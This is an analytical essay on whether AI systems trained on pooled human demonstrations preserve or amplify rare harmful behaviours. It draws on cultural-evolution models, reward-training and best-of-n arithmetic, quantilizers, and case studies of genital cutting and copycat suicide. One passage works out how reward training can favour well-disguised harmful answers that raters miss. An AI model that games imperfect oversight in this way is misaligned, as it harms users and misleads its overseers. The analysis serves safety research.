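If an assistant replaced human answers one for one, the expected number of harmful answers would stay the same. In practice, people ask for many more answers when each costs almost nothing, so the expected number rises. The risk is also spread differently. If one contractor in 10,000 gives dangerous advice, only that contractor's customers are exposed, and the company can find and dismiss the contractor. An assistant that gives such advice at the same rate exposes every customer to a small risk on every request. But if the developer manages to correct the assistant, every customer benefits.

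Repetition makes small rates matter more. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, someone who wants that answer and asks 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it at least once. An AI agent with the same chance of a harmful action at each step will do something harmful in almost 10 percent of tasks that take 1,000 steps.

Rates this low are easy to miss in testing. A test of 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, and a developer would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for estimating the probability of severe responses over a defined set of prompts, and applies it to ten models with downloadable weights. The estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but the researchers didn't validate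 the method at much lower probabilities.

### How closely real models match people

One objection is that real models aren't perfect imitators. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability language models gave to each person's actual responses. *Base models*, which have only been pretrained, generally got better at predicting these responses from one generation to the next. Models with further training to follow instructions, reason or process images did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, about 0.1 standard deviations, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

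Preservation therefore describes base models better than it describes finished assistants. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* supports this by scoring how far models' outputs fall from requested proportions, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Three base models averaged about 0.20, and their instruction-tuned versions scored between 0.34 and 0.54. Even the base models failed on the more complicated targets.

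Finished assistants can lose a minority behavior completely. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, gave ten models an unpublished 2010 Korean survey about buying instant noodles. People refused to buy any brand in about 5 percent of responses, but four models bought noodles under every condition. The models did better at predicting which brand people would choose, and several came close to the human proportions. Every model did worse at predicting how many packs people would buy than a simple rule that repeated the overall human distribution each time.

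A model's departures from the right proportions can also favor the minority. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 picked the likelier action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, which would eliminate any minority behavior. But Nvidia's Nemotron picked an action with a stated probability of 1 percent in 56 percent of its immediate answers. These results are only indirect evidence about rare harms, because following stated probabilities is a different skill from reproducing the proportions of training data.

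These departures aren't permanent, either. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes a form of fine-tuning intended to preserve a range of answers. On data that the models hadn't trained on, mostly human responses, it matched or improved on the pretrained versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on target distributions gave a better combination of accurate proportions and valid answers than any temperature setting. Developers can therefore train a model to imitate its demonstrators more faithfully, but a faithful imitator would also reproduce the minority's harmful behavior.

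Some models seem to distort the proportions in their pool because they are compared with the wrong part of it. Researchers had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion exaggerated the link between gender and occupation in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) shows that the exaggeration shrinks substantially, though not to zero, when the test prompts resemble the captions in that data. The same mistake is easy to make in the dimmer-switch example, where 60 percent of the answers about dimmers recommended the reckless shortcut and no answers on other topics were reckless. If half of a tester's questions are about dimmers, a perfect imitator will recommend the shortcut 30 percent of the time and will seem to have tripled the pool's overall rate of reckless advice.

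## The case that pooling amplifies rare harms

A faithful imitator preserves the shortcut because it responds only to frequency. Most learners also respond to other things, such as how easy an answer is to follow or how good its writer seems. If any of these favors the shortcut, it can become common even if it starts out rare, though it will need more rounds of copying or stronger selection.

### Multiplying the odds

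Suppose each demonstration of the shortcut has w times as much influence on learners as a demonstration of the safe method. If p is the shortcut's frequency, its frequency among the learners is

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), because each round of copying multiplies the odds by w. With w = 1.1, a shortcut that starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9 and passes even odds after 24 rounds. A shortcut that starts at one in a thousand takes 73 rounds, and one that starts at one in a million takes 145. Making the shortcut ten times rarer delays it by only about 24 rounds. With w = 100, a single round takes the shortcut from 10 percent to about 92 percent.

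Content bias, payoff bias and prestige bias all fit this formula, or come very close. In *Model 4*, learners choose whom to copy in proportion to each demonstrator's payoff. If the safe method pays 1 and the shortcut pays 1 + s, then w is exactly 1 + s. *Model 3*, the same tutorial's chapter on content bias, has people meet a random demonstrator and switch to the more appealing behavior with probability s, which gives

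p′ = p + p(1 − p)s

At s = 0.1, this rule multiplies the odds by 1.10 to 1.11, depending on p. Henrich (2001) uses the same equation, with a single number for the combined strength of content and prestige bias.

Learners can favor the shortcut because of its content, its apparent success or the standing of the people who recommend it, and none of these has much to do with safety. Henrich points out that a taste for salty, fatty food, which once helped people survive, may now lead them to copy unhealthy habits.

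The early stages are easy to miss. At w = 1.1, a shortcut that starts at one in a thousand is still below 1 percent after 24 rounds, and takes about 24 more to reach 10 percent.

### Traits that travel together

A harmful behavior can also spread without any appeal of its own if the people who show it are worth copying for other reasons. *Model 4* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated people. One percent have a skill that raises their payoff by a tenth, and nearly all of them also have a habit that does nothing for their payoff and is uncommon among everyone else. Learners pick demonstrators by payoff and copy both traits. Over 150 generations, the skill spreads to nearly everyone, carrying the habit from about 6 percent of the population to about 95 percent. If the two traits start out unlinked, the habit's frequency only drifts.

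The tutorial poses the case of a habit that lowers its owner's payoff as an exercise, and we can solve it with the odds formula. If the habit lowers the payoff by 0.02, people with both traits earn 1.08, people with only the skill earn 1.10, and people with neither earn 1. The habit still becomes the majority behavior after about 60 generations, peaks at 73 percent, and keeps its majority for roughly a hundred generations before people with only the skill displace it. They never displace it if nobody has the skill without the habit to begin with. They also don't displace it if the habit harms someone other than its owner, because the owner's payoff is then unchanged.

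Developers do something similar when they keep data only from their best demonstrators. Suppose the company keeps only the answers from the 25 contractors with the highest customer ratings, and eight of the ten reckless contractors are among them because they write well. The shortcut then makes up 32 percent of the data. The filter keeps 80 percent of the reckless contractors and 19 percent of the careful ones, so w is about 4.2.

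### A remedy that spreads because it fails

Harmful behavior can spread even if learners have no preference for it or for the people who show it. In *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modeled sick people copying the home remedies they see other sick people use. People stop demonstrating a remedy once it cures them, so a useless remedy is demonstrated for longer.

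The model follows one user and counts the people that user converts. While ill, the user converts c others per year. The demonstration can end through natural recovery (at rate r), extra recovery caused by the remedy (t, which is negative if the remedy slows recovery), death (m), or giving up on the remedy (h). The average time spent demonstrating is 1 divided by the sum of these rates, so the expected number of converts is

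W = c / (r + t + h + m)

A remedy needs a W above 1 to keep spreading. Users also give up sooner on remedies that don't seem to work:

h = H·e^(−a(r + t))

H is the rate at which users abandon a remedy that prevents recovery entirely, and a sets how quickly the abandonment rate falls as recovery speeds up. Users therefore abandon a better remedy at a lower rate, but they also recover sooner, which leaves them less time to demonstrate it.

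In the standard version, an ill user converts 12 people a year, an untreated illness lasts two months on average (r = 6), a is 0.5 and H is about 40. The table shows the equations' results for three remedies under these conditions and three variations. In the last two columns, respectively, recovered users convert 1.2 people a year and the illness returns after six months on average.

| Effect of the remedy | Shown only while ill | Same, with H halved | Also shown after recovery | Illness returns |
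|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery half as fast | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| None | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Recovery twice as fast | 0.99 | 0.99 | 11.3 | 15.4 |

In the first column, the useless remedy spreads and the good one slowly dies out. But Tanaka and colleagues set H to the value at which a useless remedy spreads best, so the column shows only that this can happen, not that it usually does.

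More generally, W is highest when r + t equals ln(aH)/a. The remedy that spreads best is harmful if users would abandon a useless one at a rate below 1/a, which here means less than twice a year. With H halved, users meet this condition, and the remedy that spreads best lengthens the illness from 2 months to 2.6. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people may persist with a remedy this long when social norms favor a traditional remedy or when the remedy was costly to learn.

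The result reverses easily. If recovered users go on recommending the remedy and convert c₂ people a year, the total becomes

W = c/λ + c₂(r + t) / [λ(h + m₂)]

where λ is the sum r + t + h + m and m₂ is the death rate of healthy people. The factor (r + t)/λ is the chance that a user recovers while still using the remedy, and 1/(h + m₂) is how long that person then stays with it. For the remedy that doubles the speed of recovery, this is almost nine years. A recovered user who converts one person every 16 years is enough for that remedy to overtake the useless one.

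Recurring illness also favors good remedies, because each relapse starts another demonstration. If v is the chance that a user recovers and later relapses while still using the remedy, the first formula's result is divided by 1 − v. The value of v is 0.94 for the good remedy and 0.37 for the useless one. The risk in the model therefore applies mainly to illnesses that people get once and treat with remedies they stop mentioning when they are well.

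In their model, Tanaka and colleagues also assume that observers can't judge how well a remedy works for someone else. They argue that an observer would have to know whether the other person had the same illness and would have recovered anyway. They accept that if people strongly preferred effective remedies, only effective ones would spread.

The counterpart in machine learning is a pool in which failure produces more data than success. This happened in Guo and colleagues' study, where the inexperienced robot operators made long recordings. Something similar could happen on the web if people whose lights still flicker after a repair post about it for weeks, while those whose repair worked write nothing. A model trained on those posts would show the failed method more often than people use it. Strictly speaking, the model would be preserving the harm, not amplifying it, because the excess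 is already in the pool.

### Selection in machines

Training by reward applies the odds formula almost directly, at least in theory. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write its usual goal as the average reward minus the penalty for drifting, which is a number β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the reckless answers earn one reward and all the safe answers another, the shortcut's odds are multiplied by

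w = e^(reward difference / β)

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. If the shortcut scores 0.22 higher than the safe method, perhaps because its answers are shorter, it rises from 10 percent to half of all answers. With an advantage of 0.46, it rises to about 92 percent. A shortcut that starts at one in a thousand answers needs an advantage of 0.69 to reach half.

Halving β squares w, so a small change in the penalty can have a large effect. With an advantage of 0.2, the shortcut reaches 45 percent at β = 0.1 and 86 percent at β = 0.05. Li and Liu use the formula to explain why behavior can seem to change suddenly during this kind of training.

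Rarity does offer some protection. On a scale from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1, w can't exceed about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million behavior would rise to about 2 percent at most. The formula also describes an ideal result, whereas real training can reward only what the model attempts. Li and Liu note that ordinary sampling may never complete a behavior that requires a long series of unlikely steps. Experiments are needed to determine how reward training affects rare behavior in practice.

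Developers can also select answers after training, by having the model write several and a scorer pick the best. If the scorer always rates the shortcut highest, it will pick the shortcut whenever at least one answer contains it. With 16 independent answers, each with a 10 percent chance of containing the shortcut, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. The result depends far more on the selection rule than on the number of answers. With eleven answers, a majority vote would choose the shortcut about 3 times in 10,000, while this scorer would choose it 69 percent of the time.

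Picking the best of n answers can't make any behavior more than n times as common, so a shortcut found in one in a thousand answers reaches at most 1.6 percent when n is 16. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with a similar limit, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected usefulness, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

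The limit follows from the definition of a quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction originally had a total probability of q, so rescaling that total to 1 multiplies each action's probability by 1/q. The probability of every other action drops to zero. At q = 0.1, a harm with a frequency of one in a thousand can rise to at most one in a hundred, and expected harm can rise at most tenfold. But a harm that starts at 10 percent could fill the whole top tenth, in which case the quantilizer would take only harmful actions.

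Taylor also proved that no other method that chooses equally useful actions can guarantee less harm. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why a system that always takes the highest-ranked action has no such guarantee. It may settle on an action that people almost never take, and nothing limits how harmful that action could be.

The guarantee weakens with repetition. A quantilizer that picks from the top half at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular ten-step sequence by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the method depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If that distribution is a pool that includes reckless contractors, their behavior is part of the quantilizer's starting point.

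### The same arithmetic can remove harm

The odds formula amplifies whichever behavior raters favor, harmful or safe. If raters recognize the danger and w is 1/100, a single step cuts the shortcut's frequency from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. A scorer that always prefers answers without the shortcut would select it only if all 16 answers contained it. The probability of that is 10⁻¹⁶, lower than the probability that the shortcut wins a majority vote among 16 answers.

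Selection can also make rare good behavior more common. Suppose one contractor in a hundred tells readers to check the wires with a voltage tester before touching them. A majority vote of three would nearly eliminate that advice, whereas giving it a weight of 100 would put it in about half of all answers. A company that wants its assistant to learn from its best contractors has to consider more than how often each behavior appears.

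This objection is correct. Pooling does not always amplify rare harms, because the outcome depends on what the score rewards. But a score reduces harm only to the extent that it detects harm, and detecting most of it may not be enough.

Suppose raters give every safe answer 0.6. They recognize 95 percent of the reckless answers and give them 0, but they miss the well-disguised danger in the other 5 percent and give those 1. Reckless answers then average 0.05, far below the safe ones. Yet with β = 0.1, the formula predicts that reward training will raise reckless answers from 10 percent of all answers to 23 percent, almost all of them disguised. Training multiplies the odds of a disguised answer relative to a safe one by e⁴, or about 55, which more than offsets the drop in reckless answers that raters recognize.

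Raters are most likely to miss the harms that demonstrators also miss, such as delayed ones, so neither voting nor selection will reliably remove these harms without better evidence about consequences.

### When conformity blocks a rare behavior

Learners may use frequency and other information together, and conformity can then stop a behavior that would otherwise spread. Henrich combines the two by letting the overall bias B change with frequency:

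p′ = p + p(1 − p)B, where B = b(1 − k) + k(2p − 1)

The constant b is the behavior's advantage from content and prestige, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight that learners give to conformity. While the behavior is rare, the conformity term is negative. The behavior spreads only if its frequency is above

p* = 1/2 − b(1 − k)/(2k)

With k = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 30 percent, so a shortcut with a frequency of 10 percent declines even though learners find it appealing. If k stays at 0.2 and b is 0.25 or more, the threshold disappears and the shortcut can spread from any frequency. If k is above 0.5, no rare behavior can spread, however appealing it is.

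This protection can fail abruptly. Above the threshold the shortcut spreads, and once its share passes one half, conformity speeds its growth. Henrich notes that governments and other organizations sometimes pay people to adopt an innovation until it is common enough to spread unaided, which is often thought to happen at between 20 and 30 percent adoption. A burst of reckless answers from any source could likewise make the shortcut common enough to spread on its own.

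Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, asked how much conformity serves learners best. Each learner observes a few demonstrators and combines the number showing each behavior with the payoffs they report. Suppose there are three demonstrators, learners weigh numbers and payoffs equally, and D is the strength of conformity, as in Boyd and Richerson's equation. A learner who sees both behaviors adopts the one shown by a single demonstrator with probability

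(1 − D + its payoff) / (3 + both payoffs)

A rare behavior with frequency p appears in about 3p of the groups, so its frequency is multiplied each generation by roughly three times the probability that a learner who observes such a group adopts it. The table shows the result when one behavior has a payoff of 1.5 and the other has a payoff of 1.

| Strength of conformity, D | Rare behavior pays more | Rare behavior pays less |
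|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Numbers above 1 mean that the behavior spreads. Without conformity, even the inferior newcomer spreads, a side effect of how the model combines the two kinds of information. Moderate conformity lets the better newcomer spread but stops the worse one, and full conformity stops both. When Hong let conformity evolve in simulations, it generally settled at a moderate level, whereas in Henrich and Boyd's simulations it settled near the maximum. Hong attributes the difference to the learners in Hong's model, who had no evidence of their own and depended on what they saw others get.

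But "better" in this model means a higher visible payoff. If the shortcut looks one and a half times as good as the safe method, it spreads despite moderate conformity. Only strong conformity prevents this, and it would also prevent a rare safety practice from spreading when it deserved to.

The two forces can act on a language model in sequence, with reward training multiplying the odds and a low temperature then raising them to a power. Suppose a single token decides between the shortcut and the safe method, and the shortcut starts at 10 percent. If training multiplies its odds by 5, its probability rises to 36 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 then lowers it to 24 percent. If training multiplies its odds by 20, its probability rises to 69 percent, and the same temperature raises it to 83 percent. The low temperature favors the shortcut only if training has already made it more likely than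 the safe method, which here requires multiplying its odds by more than 9.

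## What the human record shows about learning biases and harmful customs

Different copying rules dilute, preserve or amplify a minority behavior, and people could use any of these rules or a mixture. Experiments can measure which rules people use when only a few influences are present. The history of harmful customs is harder to interpret, but it shows what happened when every influence acted at once.

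### Do people favor the majority?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong one. Some people repeated the actors' answer, and the experiment became the standard demonstration of conformity. Boyd and Richerson define conformity differently, as copying the majority more often than its share of the group would predict.

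Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, compared Asch's figures with that definition. Participants gave the wrong answer less often than the actors' share of the group, which ranged from half to fifteen sixteenths. But participants could also see the right answer, so the experiment can't separate the group's influence from what they saw for themselves, and it doesn't prove that people resist majorities.

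Efferson and colleagues isolated the influence of numbers by having 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology. Payoffs varied at random, but one color paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Thirty "informed" students saw what each choice earned them. The other 40 saw only how a group of five informed students had just chosen, such as three red and two blue. Over 25 rounds, the share of informed students choosing the better color rose by about 30 percentage points, so following their majority was a good strategy.

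Afterward, 28 of the 40 said they had tended to follow the majority. Their choices closely matched Boyd and Richerson's rule, with an estimated strength of conformity, D, of 0.38. At that strength, a person copies a color chosen by only one of the five informed students 12 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. The other 12 students largely ignored the numbers, which cost them money. In general, students who conformed more strongly earned more.

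A minority of learners who ignore how many people make each choice can cancel the dilution. If those 12 students picked each color half the time, all 40 students together would pick a color shown by 20 percent of the informed students about 24 percent of the time.

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, studied how the number of options affects conformity. They analyzed results from 74 people, most of them students, who had three seconds to find the longest of two to six lines. Participants then saw the real choices of others in their group and could change their answers, with money at stake. According to the fitted curves, if 80 percent of the others had chosen a particular line, the chance of switching to it was 59 percent with two lines and over 99 percent with six. Agreement is stronger evidence when people have more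 options to choose from. If only 10 percent of the others had chosen an option, the chance of switching to it was only about 1 percent.

Muthukrishna and colleagues classified 97 percent of participants as conformist in this experiment and 91 percent in a second experiment with only two lines. They measured how steeply the chance of choosing an option rises with its popularity, a looser standard than Boyd and Richerson's. With two lines, for example, a majority of 80 percent led only 59 percent of the people who could have switched to do so. As in Asch's experiments, participants could also rely on their own impressions.

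Conformity looks weaker outside the laboratory. In *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, Claidière, Bowler and colleagues (2014) studied zoo visitors who could win a small prize by answering questions on a card, in either writing or a drawing. The researchers varied the proportion of written cards on display. The display strongly affected visitors' choices, but the effect was roughly linear rather than conformist.

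The visitors also had a slight preference for writing. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, the report of the original experiment, calculates that if the first display held only drawings and each later display used cards from the session before, writing would gradually rise to about 80 percent. A small content bias could therefore turn a behavior that nobody demonstrated at first into the most common one.

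### The pull of content

Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, found evidence of content bias in a drawing game. Four groups of eight people had to communicate 16 concepts by drawing on a shared screen without using words. They played in pairs, changing partners until each person had played with everyone else in their group. On average, a group started with about four different signs for a concept and ended with fewer than two. One group at first drew "soap opera" as a television, a shower, a heart, or a bar of soap with a musical note, and eventually settled on the soap and note.

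Tamariz and colleagues analyzed 64 histories, one for each of 16 concepts in each of four groups. For each history, they searched for the combination of biases that made the observed choices most probable. The best combination included some content bias in 95 percent of the histories, but that figure overstates the evidence because a bias can improve the fit slightly by chance. By their stricter test, 37 percent of the histories showed clear evidence of content bias, and 28 percent were indistinguishable from random copying.

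The model also risks circularity because it infers which sign was appealing from the choices themselves, so "appealing" could simply mean "successful". Later experiments with the same drawings reduce this worry. People who had never played the game recognized the final signs faster and more accurately than the original ones, and recalled them faster.

The study also looked at whether players preferred their own earlier signs or their partner's. They mostly favored their own, keeping a sign until they saw a better one. As a result, rare signs stayed in use longer, which gave a good one more time to spread. The study didn't test whether people copied the majority.

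Unlike a preference for good signs, some content biases can cause harm. In some experiments, each participant reads a story and retells it to the next, as in the game of telephone. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such methods, negative information survives retelling better than positive information, and details that fit a stereotype survive better than those that contradict it.

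### Why a population's behavior rarely identifies the bias

Researchers usually can't run experiments on real customs, so they try to infer learning biases from how common each behavior is. When people conform, their chance of copying a behavior follows an S-shaped curve as the behavior becomes more common. Many studies have treated that curve as proof of conformity.

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, checked this by simulating populations of 100 people under ten sets of conditions. The results from two sets without conformity still fit an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. In one of these, everyone copied at random from the same five demonstrators. A group of five is usually more lopsided than the population it comes from, so people copy its majority behavior more often than that behavior's frequency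 in the population would suggest.

In the other, people preferred one behavior. They copied it whenever they met it but copied the alternative only some of the time, for example one time in five. If 20 percent of people show the alternative, a learner meets it 20 percent of the time and copies it 4 percent of the time. Learners copy it so seldom because they dislike it, which is also why it is rare. A researcher who saw only the 20 and 4 percent figures might instead conclude that learners were avoiding the behavior because it was in the minority.

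This ambiguity affects predictions about harm. If learners avoid a harmful practice because it is rare, a burst of publicity could push its frequency past one half and make it spread. If they avoid it because they dislike it, the same publicity should have little lasting effect.

Data collected over time can help distinguish between ways of learning that look alike at a single moment. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated populations in which people learned either only from parents or also from others of their own age. At a single moment, the two produced similar levels of diversity, with distributions that overlapped by 84 percent even when culture changed rapidly. But they could be told apart completely by how long each behavior remained the most common. Kandler and colleagues recommend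 using such data to rule out explanations that don't fit, because more than one often will.

### Cutting as a marriage convention

Female genital cutting is one of the few harmful customs for which researchers have used detailed local data to test a precise theory of why the custom persists. The term covers any procedure that removes or injures part of a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause severe pain, bleeding, infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. An estimated 200 million women and girls alive today have undergone it.

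The most influential theory came from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who noticed as a graduate student that the practice resembled footbinding in China. According to UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10*, footbinding had also been tied to a daughter's chances of marriage, and it ended in a single generation after lasting a thousand years. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) explained both practices as conventions. Parents may wish the custom didn't exist, but no family can abandon it alone without making its daughters hard to marry.

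Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, express the theory as a simple game. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Success is worth b to each family, and cutting costs c, which is less than b. If a share x of families cut, the expected payoffs are

cutting: xb − c

not cutting: (1 − x)b

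These are equal when

x = (b + c) / (2b)

If b is 10 and c is 2, the tipping point is 60 percent. Above it, cutting leaves a family better off than not cutting, so it spreads to every family, although all of them would be better off if nobody cut (10 each instead of 8). Below it, cutting disappears. Because c is greater than zero, the tipping point is always above one half, so in this model a harmful practice followed by a minority always dies out.

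The theory gave development agencies a strategy. If enough families agree to stop at the same time and announce it, uncut daughters in the remaining families should then have better prospects. Agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on such programs, many of which lead up to a public declaration.

### Neighbors who disagree

If the theory is right, nearly all families in a community should cut their daughters, or nearly none should. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, with about 2,300 girls who were starting school. Parents have reasons to misreport the practice, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in early childhood. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors giving routine school examinations asked the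 girls whether they had been "purified", the local term.

One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fit the data far better than one that allowed only a high-rate type and a low-rate type.

Efferson and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that each community contains two separate marriage markets, one for each custom, as a defender of the convention theory might propose. When they extended the game to let families sort themselves into separate markets, a lasting mixture within a community was still impossible. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of how readily they associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. The scores formed a single cluster, both overall and in each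 community, whereas two opposed norms should have produced two.

This is strong evidence against the simple convention theory in Gezira. Marriage may still matter, because some families in every community said they would refuse a match over the other family's cutting practices.

Mixed rates make sense if families differ in how much they care about cutting for its own sake. Suppose that out of 100 families, 20 will cut whatever others do, 50 will stop whatever others do, and 30 will cut only if at least 40 percent of families do. If everyone cuts at first, the 50 stop and the rate falls to 50 percent, which is enough to keep the 30 followers cutting. If only the committed 20 cut at first, the followers never join them, and the rate stays at 20 percent. Communities with different mixtures of families would settle at many different rates, as the Sudanese communities appear to have done.

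The same example shows how a public declaration could succeed or fail. If it persuades 11 of the followers to stop, the rate drops to 39 percent, the other 19 followers stop too, and cutting falls to 20 percent. If only the 50 families who had already stopped take part, nothing changes. Vogt described this second risk when the University of Zurich announced the Sudanese results. A declaration may attract mainly families who were already inclined to stop, while the others have private reasons for cutting that don't depend on their neighbors.

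National figures can't test the theory in the same way. *Cohort analysis of the state of female genital cutting in Nigeria* gives a cutting rate of 20 percent among women of reproductive age, with regional rates from 6 percent in the North East to 35 percent in the South East. A national rate of 20 percent could result if communities everywhere were mixed, or if everyone cut in a fifth of communities and no one did in the rest.

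Theories of copying may also be incomplete. Hagen and Scelza (2024) object in *Sex ratios and gender norms* that models of cultural change usually treat influence as voluntary and pay little attention to coercion. Adults decide whether a young girl undergoes genital cutting, and she bears the harm, some of it years later in childbirth. The people who continue the custom therefore get little of the direct feedback that might lead them to give it up.

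### A minority preference in Ethiopia

The Arsi Oromo, a farming and herding people in Ethiopia, once required female genital cutting before marriage. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (Myers, Gurmu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid decline in the practice. In 2010, mothers reported that 87 percent of their married daughters aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53 percent of those under 25. Uncut women can now marry.

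In 2021 and 2022, Myers and colleagues asked 5,163 adults in nine neighboring districts whether they would want genital cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law. Overall, 6.3 percent said yes, with district figures ranging from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. The two largest districts were similar in age, education and balance of men and women, yet support was 12.1 percent in one and 2.3 percent in the other.

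Most supporters knew they were in the minority. Of those who wanted cutting, 78 percent expected their neighbors to disapprove if a local family arranged it. Only 3 percent both expected approval and believed that at least a tenth of local men or women wanted cutting. So most of this support can't depend on a belief that everyone else favors the practice.

Support was still clustered. About half of the participants also named the people they chatted with, respected, or could borrow money from. In all three networks, people with a tie to a supporter were more likely to be supporters, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and district. Support was not clearly clustered among people who would go to each other for advice about a daughter's marriage, although the convention theory would lead us to expect it there.

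Myers and colleagues interpret the clusters as signs of social influence, arguing that few people would choose whom to chat with or borrow from based on views about cutting. This is reasonable but unproven, because a single survey can't establish whether the friendship or the opinion came first. The true level of support is also uncertain. A 2016 study that used indirect questions to protect respondents' privacy estimated it at 22 percent.

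Neither Boyd and Richerson's conformity nor random copying fully explains this pattern. A conformist who sampled the whole district would almost never find a majority in favor of cutting. But people learn from the few others they know, and a view held by 6 percent of a district can be common in one circle of friends. Such circles may slow the practice's final disappearance or may be a stage on the way to it. Myers and colleagues point out that no one has worked out how fast a failing convention should collapse, so even this low rate doesn't conclusively refute Mackie's theory.

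### A rare harm that spreads in bursts

Suicide has never become common as cutting did, but imitation appears to make it more frequent for short periods. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined 14 studies on the effect of news reports of a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by an average of 13 percent (uncertainty range 8 to 18 percent) over follow-up periods that were typically about four weeks. General reporting on suicide had no detectable effect.

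An increase of this size would go unnoticed in a small town, but in a country with 3,500 suicides a month, it would mean about 455 more deaths. The timing supports imitation as the cause, although national statistics can't establish why any individual died.

Mesoudi simulated the spread of suicide by imitation in *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide* (2009). When the simulated people learned from their neighbors, suicides clustered in particular places at particular times. Partly similar clusters appeared when similar people tended to live near one another, so a local cluster doesn't prove that anyone copied. When one source reached everybody at once, as news media do, suicides clustered in time across the whole population, but only if social learning was weak. Mesoudi suggests that social learning may be weak in reality because people copy only those who are prestigious or similar to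 themselves.

Prestige would help explain why reports about celebrities have an effect that general reporting lacks, but not why the increase in deaths ends. It probably ends because each death leads, on average, to far fewer than one other. If that average is R, an initial rise of 100 deaths levels off at a total of 100/(1 − R), which is 125 if R is 0.2. If R were above 1, the total would keep growing. The same threshold determined whether a remedy spread in Tanaka and colleagues' model.

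Imitation can also be protective. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide but came through the crisis without attempting it. The study can't prove the stories caused the decline, but it suggests that public examples of coping may influence people too.

### Which harms disappeared and which lasted

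How common a harm was doesn't explain these outcomes. Footbinding was an established custom, and it vanished within a generation. Among the Arsi Oromo, cutting was once required for marriage, and few people now openly support it. Both practices declined when families could find marriages for their daughters without them, although in Ethiopia a legal ban and wider schooling may also have contributed.

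Cutting persisted at middling rates in Gezira, where families disagreed about its value and the people who chose it weren't the ones it injured. The clusters in Ethiopia suggest that close relationships can also sustain a practice after most of the surrounding population has rejected it. The clearest increase in a rare harm came after a famous person's demonstration reached millions of people at once, and the increase faded within weeks or months. None of these cases shows a rare harm growing steadily into the majority behavior, although the models of content and prestige bias allow this.

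The human record is a poor guide to how often rare harmful customs take over, because customs that vanished early left few traces. Suppose one person in each of 1,000 villages of 100 people takes up a new harmful custom, and everyone copies at random. On average, the custom will become universal in ten villages and disappear from the other 990, in most of them within about ten rounds of copying. A historian with records from only those ten will conclude that rare harmful customs tend to take over.

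## What robots learn from good and bad teachers together

Robot researchers can choose whose demonstrations to include, train a robot on them, and count how often it succeeds. This is close to rerunning the history of a custom with different teachers, which nobody can do. Robots also raise a problem that is less obvious with customs or written advice. Because movements vary continuously, a robot that has seen two ways of doing a job can do something in between that no teacher demonstrated.

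### When two good routes average into a bad one

In behavior cloning, a program called a *policy* learns to reproduce the operators' movements. It takes in what the robot senses, such as a camera image, and outputs the next movement. A common measure of its error is the squared distance between its movement and the operator's.

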